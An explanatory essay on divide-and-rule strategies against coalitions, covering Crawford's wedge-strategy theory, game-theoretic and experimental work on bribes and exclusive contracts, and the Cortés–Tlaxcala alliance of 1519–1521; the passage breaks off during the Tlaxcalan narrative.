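# How dominant powers split coalitions with side payments, separate deals and threats, and whether AI makes it easier

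## What it means to split a coalition

Splitting a coalition means getting some of its members to leave, or some likely members to stay out, so that the rest are too weak to stop the power they fear. States do this to hostile alliances, and large companies sometimes do it to groups of rivals. It is commonly called divide and rule, and scholars of international relations call it a "wedge strategy". AI systems that can study each party's interests and bargain with many parties at once could make it easier, but that depends largely on what made it hard before.

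An anti-hegemonic coalition is a group of weaker parties that combine to stop one actor from dominating them all. Each would lose to the strong power alone, but together they may win, or at least look dangerous enough to deter an attack. Members pay for armies, give up trade with the strong power and risk fighting over somebody else's territory, so each would prefer that the others bore most of these burdens. They also don't all fear the strong power equally. The divider, the actor that tries to keep them apart, exploits these differences.

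Splitting a coalition changes what its members do with their armies but leaves those armies intact, whereas defeating it destroys its means of resisting. Splitting usually takes fewer resources and can happen before any fighting starts. It is also easier to undo, since a state that has become neutral still has its whole army and can later decide to rejoin the coalition.

### Four invented states

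Suppose that Dorn, with 100,000 soldiers, wants control of a river on which three smaller states, Avel, Brin and Cass, also trade. The three states have 40,000 soldiers each. Together they have 120,000, so Dorn doesn't try to take the river. Any two of them would have only 80,000. The coalition's quorum, the smallest number of members it needs to work, is therefore three. Each state is a pivotal member, which means that the coalition would fail if that state left. If Dorn had only 70,000 soldiers, any two states could hold it off, so Dorn would have to win over two states instead of one.

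Voting rules can produce the same situation even when no soldiers are involved. NATO decides by unanimity, so a rival can gain a great deal by winning over a single member, even a very weak one. The political scientist Timothy Crawford made this point at a seminar that Lee summarised in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022).

Avel and Brin would each lose 10 million crowns a year if Dorn controlled the river. Cass, which trades mostly by sea, would lose 3 million. But Cass would save 1 million a year by bringing its army home, so its reservation price, the smallest offer for which it would leave the coalition, is 2 million a year. If Dorn pays, the money is a side payment, a term that also covers territory, access and protection. The agreement is a separate deal because Dorn and Cass made it without the others; in wartime it would be a separate peace. With 2 million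 a year, Cass breaks even, but Avel and Brin lose the river. This harm to the members left behind is the deal's externality. Formal models of such bargains start from the gap between the payment and the other members' losses.

Cass has reason to worry, because once Avel and Brin have lost, it faces Dorn alone and nothing obliges Dorn to keep paying. Dorn therefore needs to make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that Cass believes because Dorn either couldn't break it or would be worse off if it did.

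Dorn can use inducements, threats and separate deals. It can offer Cass an inducement that meets its price for leaving, or it can lower that price with a threat. If Cass expects raids on its port to cost it 1.5 million a year for as long as it stays in the coalition, it will leave for half a million. The inducement or threat usually comes as part of a separate deal, and when Avel and Brin see that Cass has signed one, they start to wonder which of them will be next.

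The aims differ too. Dorn may want to stop Cass from joining the coalition, make it neutral once it has joined, or bring it over to Dorn's side. Neutrality is enough here, since Dorn's 100,000 soldiers would then face 80,000. With Cass as an ally Dorn would have 140,000, but Cass would surely ask for more to fight its neighbours than to stay at home. Crawford gives similar advice in Lee's summary, which says that splitting a coalition requires large sacrifices and that a less ambitious goal is sometimes more rewarding.

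### Why concessions might divide better than threats

Crawford has also written the fullest theory of how great powers split coalitions. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) starts from the claim that wedge strategies can bring about alignments that would otherwise be unlikely. In his view, the strategies likely to have large effects use selective accommodation, which means conceding to a lesser opponent while holding firm against the main one, in order to isolate it. Conceding to every opponent may calm them all, but it doesn't isolate any of them.

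The argument against threats is that members joined the coalition because they felt in danger, and a threat confirms the danger. A frightened member is then likely to seek protection from the same partner that the divider wants it to abandon. A concession instead weakens the member's reason for staying in the coalition and gives it something to lose by going back. Defense Priorities' *Assessing the China Russia quasi alliance* (2026) applies this reasoning to China and Russia, arguing that their cooperation is still mainly commercial but that overly confrontational American policies could push them closer together. It proposes improving relations with both at once. That may be good policy, but it is not selective accommodation in Crawford's sense, because it does not single out one of the two.

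Both defensive and expansionist powers can use the method. A defensive power accommodates a lesser threat to keep it from joining the greater one, as Britain tried to do with Italy in the late 1930s. An expansionist power wants the states that might block it to leave the resisting to others (buck-passing), join the stronger side (bandwagoning), or try to escape notice. Crawford's example is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939.

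Recent evidence slightly favours his view. Lee also reports a study by David Wallsh, Andrew Taffer and Dmitry Gorenburg, analysts at the American research organisation CNA, of six attempts between 2013 and 2021 to loosen American alliances: Russia's towards Germany, Greece and Turkey, and China's towards South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. They found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales as an inducement to create division between Turkey and the rest of NATO. Pressure on Australia drew it closer to the United States. The analysts concluded that rewards generally work better than coercion. But they also found that China and Russia seemed to prefer rewards and often turned to more coercive methods when rewards failed. Coercion's poor record may therefore partly reflect that it was often used on members that rewards had already failed to move.

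Yasuhiro Izumikawa rejects the general claim, arguing that coercion has divided coalitions in enough historical cases to contradict it. He explains these cases in terms of "reward power", the ability to give a member what it wants. Dividers usually prefer rewards, he argues, but turn to coercion when they lack the means to reward and see a grave threat in the member's alignment. *Accommodation or Coercion*, a Boston College dissertation, argues that the choice depends on how much leverage the divider has over the member and how closely that member already cooperates on security with the divider's adversary. Neither argument shows that coercion works better in general, but both make it less of a mistake than Crawford's theory suggests, because some dividers have no rewards to offer.

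### The divider's own allies

Dorn acts alone in the invented example, but real dividers mostly have allies, and Crawford counts these among the main obstacles to splitting a coalition. Suppose that Dorn has an ally, Esk, and that Cass most wants an island that Esk claims. To offer the island, Dorn must risk its friendship with Esk for a defection it may never get. Cass knows that Esk would object, so it has reason to doubt that the island will ever change hands. Crawford advises asking early on whether the divider and its allies have the same main enemy and agree on how to isolate it.

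His cases concern allies of roughly equal strength, but small allies can also get in the way. The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries* points to Israel and Saudi Arabia, which loudly opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran, the United States and other powers, and welcomed President Trump's withdrawal from it in 2018. They could not prevent the deal, but an adversary that sees such a quarrel will reasonably discount Washington's next offer. Domestic politics has a similar effect, since concessions to an enemy are often unpopular and the next government may cancel them. Both problems came up when Lee's panel discussed whether the United States could draw Russia away from China. Taffer thought that the obvious offer, help towards a settlement in Ukraine that Moscow would accept, would probably be unacceptable to American allies and voters.

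### Eight cases from two world wars

Crawford's *The power to divide* (2021) tests the theory on eight attempts at accommodation during and around the world wars. Four succeeded and four failed.

| Divider | Member | Years | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | United States | 1914–16 | Keep it neutral | Success |
| The Entente (Britain, France and Russia) | Italy | 1915 | Bring it over | Success |
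| Germany | Soviet Union | 1939 | Divide it from Britain and France | Success |
| Britain and the United States | Spain | 1940–41 | Make it neutral | Success |
| The Entente | Turkey | 1914 | Keep it neutral | Failure |
| Germany | Japan | 1915–16 | Detach it from the Entente | Failure |
| Britain and France | Italy | 1936–40 | Make it neutral | Failure |
| Germany | Turkey | 1941 | Bring it over | Failure |

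Crawford concludes that dividers do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' established or likely allies, and that dividers' own alliances can make this harder. Four of the eight attempts succeeded, but that is weak evidence of how often the method works, because a scholar comparing success with failure needs cases of both. Since all eight dividers tried concessions, the cases can show what separates good accommodation from bad, but not that threats would have done worse. They also don't support the advice to pursue modest goals. One of the two attempts to bring a coalition member over to the divider's side succeeded, as did three of the six more modest attempts.

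The two Italian cases are the most useful to compare because Britain and France were among the powers trying to split the opposing coalition both times. In 1915 they could promise Italy land that belonged to their enemy, Austria-Hungary. In the 1930s Italy's ambitions lay in the Mediterranean and Africa, where much of what it wanted was British or French. Plausibly, the concessions needed to win Italy over had therefore become too painful for Britain and France to make.

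Success did not always last. The United States entered the war against Germany in April 1917. Germany broke its own bargain with the Soviet Union by invading in June 1941, less than two years after making it. Spain never entered the Second World War.

### Were they leaving anyway?

The most serious objection is that a divider may take credit for a quarrel it did not cause. The standard example is the American opening to China. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and the United States then improved relations with both China and the Soviet Union, which were already at odds. Admirers of that policy now propose a "reverse Kissinger" to draw Russia away from China.

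China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling years before Kissinger's visit, which counts against crediting him with their split. They disagreed over the Sino-Indian border clash in 1959. Prospect's *The flaw in Trump's genius China strategy* dates a new low to August 1960, when Moscow pulled 1,390 technicians out of China. The two governments fell out in public over the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, and their soldiers exchanged fire along the border in 1969. The Diplomat's *The Reverse Kissinger Strategy Is Based on Bad History* (2025) concludes that the split had already happened by the time Kissinger arrived, and that no American wedge strategy produced it. Kissinger's own account is similar. He wrote that the policy relied on "the natural incentives and propensities of the players", a remark that appears in the Lowy Institute's *Geopolitical fantasists no Trump won't pull reverse Nixon*.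 Taffer, however, credits the United States with dividing the alliance, first by coercion and then by accommodation. This disagreement is about the 1950s and early 1960s, so Kissinger's later visit cannot settle it.

Other research suggests that the problem is common. Cunningham's *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011) compared how governments treat movements for self-determination and found that they made concessions more often to movements that were already divided. A separate deal that appears to have caused a split may therefore have come after it.

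Spain is the best case on the other side. In 1940 it had a chance to regain Gibraltar and parts of Morocco with German help, and Crawford argued in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (2008) that the leading theories of alliance cannot explain why it stayed out of the war. Britain and the United States were supplying food to Spain, which had been ravaged by civil war. When theory predicts that a state will join a war and it stays out after receiving aid, the aid is a plausible cause. But the hunger that made the food valuable also gave Spain a reason to avoid another war, even without the shipments.

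A researcher can partly test whether an offer caused a member to leave a coalition by checking whether the member was already moving towards the exit before the offer came. Private records may show what its leaders planned to do without an offer, or whether they haggled over terms, which would suggest that they had not already decided to leave for nothing. It also helps to find a similar member that received no offer, and to see what happened when payments stopped. In many cases, earlier disunity probably reduced what the divider had to offer but did not remove the need for an offer. Where coalition members have no quarrel, the divider has little to exploit. CNA's *Russia and China Have Drawn Closer* (2025) finds no obvious reason for those two states to part at present, and argues that an American strategy to divide them would first have to create one.

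### Four conditions for success

To split a coalition that would otherwise have held, a divider has to know what would get each member to leave. Dorn can offer 2 million only if it has worked out how little Cass depends on the river, and Cass has good reason to exaggerate that dependence. A member may also want something other than money, as the food shipments to Spain suggest.

The divider also has to be able to deliver what it offers. Crawford asks whether it can do so on the matters the member cares about most, on its own authority and within a reasonable time. A rich state can fail this test if what the member wants belongs to an ally or needs the approval of a hostile legislature.

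The member has to believe the divider. An inducement works only if the member expects the payments to continue after the coalition has gone. With a threat, the member must believe that the divider will carry it out if the member refuses and won't if the member complies. A member that expects an attack either way has no reason to leave.

Finally, the offer has to be better than any the rest of the coalition can make. This is why Crawford measures reward power relative to the adversary's. Avel and Brin together stand to lose 20 million a year and could easily pay Cass more than 2 million to stay. If Dorn still wins Cass over, Avel and Brin may have heard of the offer too late, failed to agree on which of them should pay, or made a promise that Cass trusted even less than Dorn's.

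## Why a coalition can be bought for less than its members lose

Dorn could win the river by paying Cass 2 million crowns a year, even though Avel and Brin would lose 20 million, because Cass counts only its own losses when it sets its price. Economists have studied the same gap between price and losses in legislatures and markets. In the 1790s, several Georgia legislators took bribes of about $1,000 each and sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below the market price. All but two of them lost their seats at the next election. In *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) use this and similar episodes to ask why legislators sell their votes for less than they lose by selling them.

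### Bribing a legislature

In their model a lobbyist wants a bill that is worth R to the lobbyist and needs Y votes to pass. The lobbyist offers each legislator a bribe, X, for a yes vote, and the legislators decide without talking to one another. A legislator who votes for a bill that fails bears a personal cost, Cp. If the bill passes, voters blame the whole legislature, and every legislator bears an outcome cost, Co, however they voted. One legislator's payoffs are then:

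| | Others vote no and the bill fails | Others vote yes and the bill passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes no** | 0 | −Co |
| **Votes yes** | X − Cp | X − Co |

If the bill is going to pass, the legislator loses Co either way, so even a tiny bribe is worth taking. If it is going to fail, the legislator will accept only a bribe of at least Cp.

When R is less than Y·Cp, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In one, all the legislators expect the bill to fail and vote no, and the lobbyist can't afford to change their minds. In the other, they all expect it to pass and vote yes without being paid. When R ≥ Y·Cp, the lobbyist can afford to pay Y legislators their full personal cost, so the only remaining equilibrium is one in which the bill passes.

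That condition doesn't include the outcome cost. Rasmusen and Ramseyer call its absence curious, but it is why bribes can be so small, since legislators don't demand compensation for a loss they can't prevent.

Their numerical example has five legislators, of whom three must vote yes. Cp is 5 and Co is 10, so a bill that passes costs the legislature 50 in all. An autocrat who bore that whole cost would refuse a bill worth 14 to the lobbyist. The legislature might pass it for nothing or might reject it, since buying three votes at 5 each would cost the lobbyist 15. For a bill worth 80, the autocrat would charge at least 50, but the legislators would pass it for almost nothing, which is the model's only equilibrium in that case.

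The table leaves out the legislator whose vote decides the outcome. Voting yes changes that legislator's payoff from 0 to X − 10, so he or she would want a payment of 10 rather than 5. Three such votes would cost 30, which the lobbyist with 80 at stake could still afford. But the condition R ≥ Y·Cp understates the money needed when legislators know their votes are decisive.

The lobbyist can do better by approaching the legislators one at a time, if each decision is public and final. Rasmusen and Ramseyer show that R then needs to reach only half of Y·Cp, which is 7.5 in the example. Even the bill worth 14 now passes without a bribe, because the first legislators know the lobbyist could buy enough of the later ones and so gain nothing by holding out.

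Rasmusen and Ramseyer also apply the model where there is no formal vote, to a dictator whose generals would all like to be rid of him but cannot easily communicate. A general who rebels alone loses his position, and perhaps his life, without removing the dictator. In a coalition, leaving corresponds to a yes vote and the coalition's collapse to the bill's passage. Rasmusen and Ramseyer also predict smaller bribes in larger legislatures, because larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

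### Three members and a quorum of two

Suppose a coalition has three members and needs at least two of them to stand. A member that stays gets 10 if the coalition stands and −2 if it falls, because the member has angered the divider and gained nothing. A member that leaves gets 0 plus whatever the divider pays it. If all three stay, they get 30 in total.

The divider publicly offers two of the members 10 each, or slightly more to break the tie. Staying can never bring them more than 10, so leaving is their best choice whatever the others do. The third member, which has no offer, would then be alone in the coalition. It would get −2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it leaves unpaid. The divider has spent 20 to break up a coalition worth 30 to its members. The two paid members break even, and the third bears the whole net loss of 10.

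With a quorum of three, the coalition fails if one member leaves. The divider pays that member 10, and the other two then leave without payment, having lost 20 between them. Requiring every member to participate therefore halves what the divider has to pay in this example.

The divider may not need to pay at all. If each member expects the other two to leave, each compares −2 from staying with 0 from leaving, and leaves. The coalition was worth 30 to its members, and it collapses only because their expectations of one another changed. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that a lobbyist should spend money on shaping expectations.

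Approaching the members in turn can have the same effect. Suppose they all know that the collapse is worth 25 to the divider, and that each decision is public and final. If the first member refuses, the divider will buy the other two for 20 and the first will end up with −2, so it leaves without being paid. The second knows that if it refuses, the divider will pay the third 10, so it also leaves without being paid, and the third follows. The divider pays nothing because the members know it would be willing to pay 20.

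Suppose the collapse is worth only 15 to the divider. Buying two members would cost more than that, so the first member knows it could save the coalition by refusing, and it demands 10 to leave. Once it has gone, the others leave unpaid as before. A divider that values the collapse at less than 10 can't break the coalition. All of this assumes the members know what the divider wants and how much it would pay, but in international politics they often don't.

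### Exclusive contracts

The best-developed version of this argument comes from competition economics. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley published it in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston extended it in 2000. In the basic model, an established seller faces a more efficient rival that needs a minimum number of customers to cover its high fixed costs. The seller pays some customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from the rival. If enough of them sign, the rival stays out of the market and everyone pays the monopoly price, including those who refused to sign.

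*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) gives a version with two buyers, and the rival needs both of them. Each buyer gets 500 if the rival enters and 165 if it doesn't, so each loses 335 when the rival is kept out. The seller gets 500 without the rival and 50 with it, so keeping the rival out is worth 450 to the seller.

If the seller has to offer both buyers the same amount, it cannot afford to compensate them, because that would cost 670. It can then succeed only if the buyers fail to coordinate on refusing. If it can treat them differently, it offers one buyer 336 and the other nothing. The first buyer signs, the rival stays away, and the two buyers together lose 670, although the seller has paid only 336. Economists call such unequal offers discriminatory, or "divide and conquer".

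The theory predicts that the seller is certain to succeed here, but it doesn't predict how much the seller will pay. When both buyers see both offers before deciding, the total payment can be anywhere from 0 to 336, because the buyers may together refuse offers that are too small. This weakens Rasmusen and Ramseyer's claim that the bribe must fall to zero whenever the briber could afford to pay. If legislators can see all the offers, they might treat a tiny bribe as a reason to vote no, and the lobbyist would then have to pay more.

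Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, explains why such bargains can hurt the group even when every party is rational. The party making the offers ends up with the total gains from all the deals, minus what each of the others could get by refusing. It can therefore profit from a deal that lowers the total, as long as the deal lowers the others' payoffs from refusing by a larger amount. When deals harm those who don't sign, too many deals get made. One application is to a corporate raider who would loot a company after buying it. Each shareholder who sells makes the remaining shares worth less, which gives the others a reason to sell.

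A separate peace can have the same effect. Once one state has made terms, its former partners have less to gain from continued resistance, so they may accept terms they would have rejected before. The divider can then offer less in later deals, so it may be willing to offer a lot to the first state that settles.

### Whom to pay first

In the three-member example, it doesn't matter which two members the divider pays, because all three value the coalition equally. Suppose instead that they get 6, 10 and 14 if the coalition holds, still 30 in total. Paying the two that value it least then costs 16, while paying the two that value it most costs 24 for the same result.

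Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves a general version of this. The payer puts the members in order and offers the first enough to accept even if nobody else does, the second enough to accept given that the first has, and so on. Segal showed in 2003 that a payer who wants to be sure of the outcome has to use some sequence of this kind, and Chan finds the best order.

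The order in which a payer should approach a coalition's members depends on who receives the benefits of cooperation. Chan finds that if everyone receives them, including those who take the payer's money, the payer should start with the members who care least about the outcome. An interest group buying votes should start with voters who are poor or care little about the result, regardless of how many votes each controls. An employer paying workers not to join a union should start with those who earn low wages or would gain little from the union, even if other workers matter more to its strength.

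When the benefits reach only those who take part, a member's importance does matter. The payer should rank members from lowest to highest by how much they value the arrangement divided by how much they contribute to others. How well connected a member is makes no difference. This surprised Chan, because earlier network research had advised paying the best-connected members most.

Alliances can resemble either case. A coalition that deters an invasion may protect a neutral neighbour almost as well as its own members, so a divider would start with the states that care least about the invasion. If the coalition mainly provides weapons or access to a shared market, a state loses those benefits by leaving, and the divider would probably approach a state earlier if it is important to the other members.

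This ranking covers only the members that the divider has already decided to win over. The divider may well have chosen them for their importance, since it makes little sense to pay a state whose departure would change nothing. Chan also assumes that the offers are public and that the divider knows exactly how much each member values the outcome, which a real divider would have to find out.

Chan shows that the same scheme is best for any payer whose expectations are no more optimistic than a middle benchmark, so the payer need not be very cautious. With two members and two choices, the benchmark assumes that the members settle on the outcome that is safer when each is unsure what the other will do. A more optimistic payer might do better by offering less and hoping that the members panic.

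### Promises that never fall due

The payments described so far depend only on what the recipient does. A divider can spend much less if they also depend on what the other members do. In 2007, Ernesto Dal Bó analysed how this works in vote buying. The briber promises a large sum to any voter whose vote decides the result. Each voter then has reason to accept, but once all have accepted, no single vote is decisive and the briber owes almost nothing.

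The divider has to make a slightly broader promise to split the three-member coalition, because a member that leaves gives up 10 if the coalition would have held had it stayed. The divider promises 11 to any member that leaves while at least one other member stays. If at least one other member stays, a member gets 11 for leaving and 10 for staying. If both others leave, it gets 0 for leaving and −2 for staying. Leaving is better in both cases, so all three leave and the divider pays nothing.

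This costs the divider less than the 20 in the original example, and unlike a panic, it doesn't depend on what the members expect of one another. But the members must trust the divider to pay. If two of them left and the third stayed, the divider would owe 22, so it must have that much available.

Segal reaches a similar result. A party that can make each deal depend on everyone's responses can threaten any member that refuses with the worst possible treatment, so each member's answer matters a great deal. He thinks this is implausible for large groups, and shows that it can fail when a reply has a small chance of getting lost. Chan notes that in practice a payer often has to rely on separate two-party contracts. States would find such conditional deals especially hard to use, because they would have to agree on who had really left the coalition and who would enforce the promise.

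### Offers made in secret

The three-member scheme works only because the unpaid member can see what the others have been offered. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when they are private and recipients hold "passive beliefs". A member with passive beliefs doesn't change its mind about what the others have been offered when it receives an unexpected offer itself.

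Suppose everyone expects the divider to pay 10 each to the first two members, after which all three will leave. Offers are secret, so the divider can cut the first member's payment to zero without the others knowing. The first member is surprised, but still believes that the second has received 10 and that both others are leaving. It expects the coalition to collapse, so it leaves for nothing. The divider can do the same to the second member. Since the divider always gains by cutting the payments, nobody can reasonably expect it to make them.

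The coalition can still collapse. If its collapse is worth 25 to the divider and the members all plan to stay, the divider can secretly offer two of them 11 each. Both accept, even though they expect the others to stay, because 11 is more than 10. The coalition's survival is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is a collapse in which nobody gets paid. Boone and colleagues predict the same for their two buyers when the offers are simultaneous and secret. If the collapse is worth only 15, the divider can't afford two secret payments, and the coalition may either hold or collapse.

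Passive beliefs are a strong assumption. A member that receives a very low offer might conclude that the divider has made low offers to everyone. It should then expect the others to stay in the coalition, and so stay too. We can't tell from theory alone which inference people will make.

### Laboratory tests

Economists have run the exclusive-contract game with volunteers who play the seller and the buyers for money. Boone and colleagues recruited 198 students at the University of Copenhagen in June 2010. Each student kept one role for 20 rounds and was matched each round with new partners from the same small group. The instructions used neutral labels instead of words like "buyer". The payoffs were those given above, so the buyers together lost 670 whenever the seller kept the rival out. Each student played under one of four sets of rules.

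| How the seller made offers | Predicted exclusion rate | Actual exclusion rate | Average total payment when the seller succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers at once | 0–100% | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers allowed, both made at once | 100% | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer hidden from the second buyer | 100% | 74% | 261 |

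Being able to make different offers hardly helped by itself (53% versus 59%, not a statistically significant difference). Approaching the buyers one at a time did help. Hiding the size of the first offer from the second buyer made no significant difference, but the second buyer always knew whether the first had accepted.

The theory predicted that a seller approaching the buyers in turn would pay 0 or 1 in total, but sellers paid about 250. When the first offer was public, no first buyer accepted 35 or less, while 63% accepted offers between 136 and 235, and 82% accepted offers between 236 and 335. Sellers seem to have learned this, since they offered the first buyer 182 on average. The average offer to the second buyer was about 6 if the first had accepted and 278 if the first had refused.

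Boone and colleagues compare these refusals to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. People in that game often reject small shares, even though accepting would make them richer. The first buyers in Copenhagen may have refused low offers for similar reasons, or may have doubted that the seller would pay the second buyer enough. Some of those doubts would have been justified, since more than a third of sellers, after a first refusal, offered the second buyer less than the amount that would have guaranteed success.

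Even so, the buyers accepted much less than they lost. Under all four sets of rules, the average payment in successful cases was between 37% and 43% of their joint loss. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a group can be bought for less than its members lose, but not that it can be bought for nothing.

The textbook method of paying one buyer heavily and the other almost nothing also did poorly when sellers made both offers at once. Sellers used it in 27% of their pairs of offers and earned 119 points on average, against 183 for all other pairs. They earned 208 when they offered both buyers moderate amounts. Moderate offers cost the seller less than paying one buyer enough to guarantee a signature, and they left the buyers with a coordination problem that the buyers often failed to solve.

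In an experiment by Landeo and Spier (2008), reported in *Naked Exclusion*, letting buyers exchange non-binding messages made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more generous terms when they had to make equal offers. Exclusion became more likely again when the buyers could still talk but the seller could make them different offers. Sellers then turned more often to divide-and-conquer offers, which gave one buyer a reason to sign anyway. Boone and colleagues report that without communication, letting the seller make different offers made no difference in this experiment or in their own.

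Landeo and Spier also found that buyers were more likely to fail to coordinate when a seller chose their payoffs than when the payoffs were given. This suggests that an active opponent does more damage than the payoffs alone would predict. Their follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), added a fourth player as the rival and found that letting the rival communicate with the buyers helped them coordinate on bringing it in. An outsider who gains from a group's unity can apparently help hold it together.

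The evidence on secrecy is less consistent. In Landeo and Spier's first experiment, secret offers reduced the seller's ability to exclude the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues ran a separate version with simultaneous secret offers and found about the same exclusion rate as with public ones, at a lower cost than when offers had to be equal. In their earlier sessions, where the same students had first played with equal offers, approaching buyers in turn raised exclusion only if the first offer was hidden. Boone and colleagues suspect that these students had grown used to doing better under equal offers and were harder to divide afterwards. No version produced the certain, costless exclusion that theory predicts under passive beliefs.

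Boone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Smith in which exclusion became more likely when the seller needed fewer buyers to sign. This fits the three-member example, where raising the quorum from two to three reduces the number of members the divider has to buy.

The students played short games for modest sums and knew exactly what they would gain or lose. Governments have longer to talk but are far less certain of each other's interests, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to alliances. The advantage the divider gains by making offers in sequence is the finding most likely to apply, because it comes from the game's structure and appeared even among players who refused to act as the theory predicted.

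### How members can raise the price

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) sorts the divider's methods into bribes, penalties and the sabotage of communication, and studies them in two standard games. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a person who cooperates alone does worst. The three-member coalition is in this position until somebody offers its members money. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain today by betraying the others but holds back because betrayal would end future cooperation.

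Sabotaging communication works in a stag hunt because members stay only if they expect the others to stay. The natural defence is to keep reliable private channels and reassure each other often. Once all three members believe that the others will stay, none of them gains by leaving, so their assurances don't need to be enforceable. In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's account, party leaders play this role by keeping legislators from rushing to support bills that none of them wants.

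Reassurance fails against a large enough bribe. A member offered 11 does better by leaving even if it is certain the others will stay, and the others know this. The coalition then has to change the payoffs. If each member deposits 5 that it forfeits by leaving, the price of each departure rises from 10 to 15. A spare member also helps. With four members and a quorum of two, the divider has to pay three members instead of two, at 10 each, for a total of 30.

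Members can also outbid the divider, as Avel and Brin could have outbid Dorn. With a quorum of three, a binding promise from the other two members would raise the price of breaking the coalition from 10 to as much as 30, the coalition's full value. Letting one leader negotiate for everyone has a similar effect, because the leader would weigh the whole group's losses. But Rasmusen and Ramseyer point out that a leader who collects the bribes may be tempted to keep them.

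Requiring the divider to offer every member the same terms would also raise the price to 30 in the original example, because the divider could no longer leave the third member unpaid. Competition authorities can sometimes impose such rules on companies. Boone and colleagues see no efficiency reason for a dominant seller to sign up its customers one after another, and suggest that authorities should also be suspicious of sellers that do. No authority can impose equal terms on a great power, but coalition members can promise to show one another every offer and to answer none until they have all met.

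A threat lowers the payment a member would accept to leave, as the threat of raids did for Cass, and the other members can restore it by covering the damage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, members can also threaten to refuse to cooperate in future with anyone who leaves. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies leaders who take from some people and share the proceeds with others to buy their support, and shows that repetition can have a limited effect. A member that has already received its share may not care much about being excluded from a coalition that is about to disappear.

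## Cortés and Tlaxcala, 1519 to 1521

In 1520 the rulers of Tlaxcala, a confederacy in central Mexico, had to choose between two possible allies. One was the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, whom Europeans later called Aztecs. The other was Hernán Cortés, a Spaniard who had landed the year before with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors. Unlike the students in the exclusive-contract experiments, who knew exactly what each choice would pay, the rulers didn't know how either ally would treat them after the war. If Tlaxcala had joined the Mexica that summer, together they would very probably have destroyed Cortés.

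Cortés is the divider in this case, since he could survive only if his possible opponents did not unite. The Tlaxcalans, however, saw the Mexica as the power that threatened to dominate everyone, and the Spaniards as a possible partner against them. Both the Spaniards and the Mexica wanted Tlaxcala as an ally.

### An old enemy and a divided council

The Mexica empire surrounded Tlaxcala but never conquered it. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled Tlaxcalan lords saying that they had fought the Mexica for more than a hundred years, and that the Mexica ruler Moctezuma could send 150,000 men against a single city (Fitch, *Tlaxcalan Leaders Tell Cortés about the Mexicas and Their History*, 2004). The Mexica also cut off Tlaxcala's trade. According to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, the Tlaxcalans had no cotton for clothes and no salt, although there were salt lakes nearby.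 Their position worsened when the neighbouring city of Cholula went over to the Mexica a year or two before the Spaniards came.

Four kings governed Tlaxcala together, but two of their houses held most of the power. Maxixcatzin's province had the main market, and Xicotencatl the Elder's controlled the army, which his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded. The historian Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that these houses were likely to take opposite sides on any major question, including what to do about the Spaniards.

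The Tlaxcalans at first fought the Spaniards. In September 1519 they placed a small party in Cortés's path, and his horsemen chased it into an ambush. By Hassig's count, the battles that followed killed more than 45 Spaniards and left about 250, not all of them fit to fight. Cortés couldn't easily retreat, because the Totonacs, who had joined him near the coast, might have deserted him if he looked weak.

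Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans were winning, but their losses were heavy too. They had seen Spanish horsemen and guns break up massed infantry, which local armies could rarely do to one another. A few hundred Spaniards fighting alongside a large Tlaxcalan army might therefore beat the Mexica. The council ordered the younger Xicotencatl to stop fighting. He refused until Maxixcatzin's troops and an allied contingent withdrew, leaving him too weak to be sure of winning.

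The Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies on 23 September, and both leading houses gave them daughters in marriage. In October the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula and installed a new ruler, who brought the city back to Tlaxcala's side. According to Spanish accounts, Cholula was plotting with a hidden Mexica army. Hassig finds no evidence of that army and suspects that the Tlaxcalans sent Cortés there, since Cholula wasn't on his route to Tenochtitlan. The massacre rid Tlaxcala of a hostile neighbour and committed the Spaniards to the war against the Mexica, because the Spaniards could hardly change sides afterwards.

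### The Mexica make an offer

Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. The city's people then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. Hassig puts the losses at more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. In an extract in Fitch's *Spaniards Learn That the Tlaxcalans Continue to Support Them* (2004), Díaz counted 440 survivors, all wounded, with twenty horses and no gunpowder. The survivors did not know whether Tlaxcala would take them in.

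Tlaxcala took the Spaniards in, though not warmly at first. In the first Tlaxcalan town they reached, the inhabitants fed them only in exchange for gold, as Cortés told the king in a letter that Fitch reproduces in *Xicotencatl and Other Tlaxcalan Leaders Promise to Help Spaniards* (2004). The Franciscan chronicler Torquemada describes women in mourning who asked the Spaniards what had become of their husbands and sons. Some Tlaxcalans asked whether the Spaniards had come to eat up their property. Cortés fell dangerously ill from a head wound, and most of his men formally demanded that he retreat to the coast.

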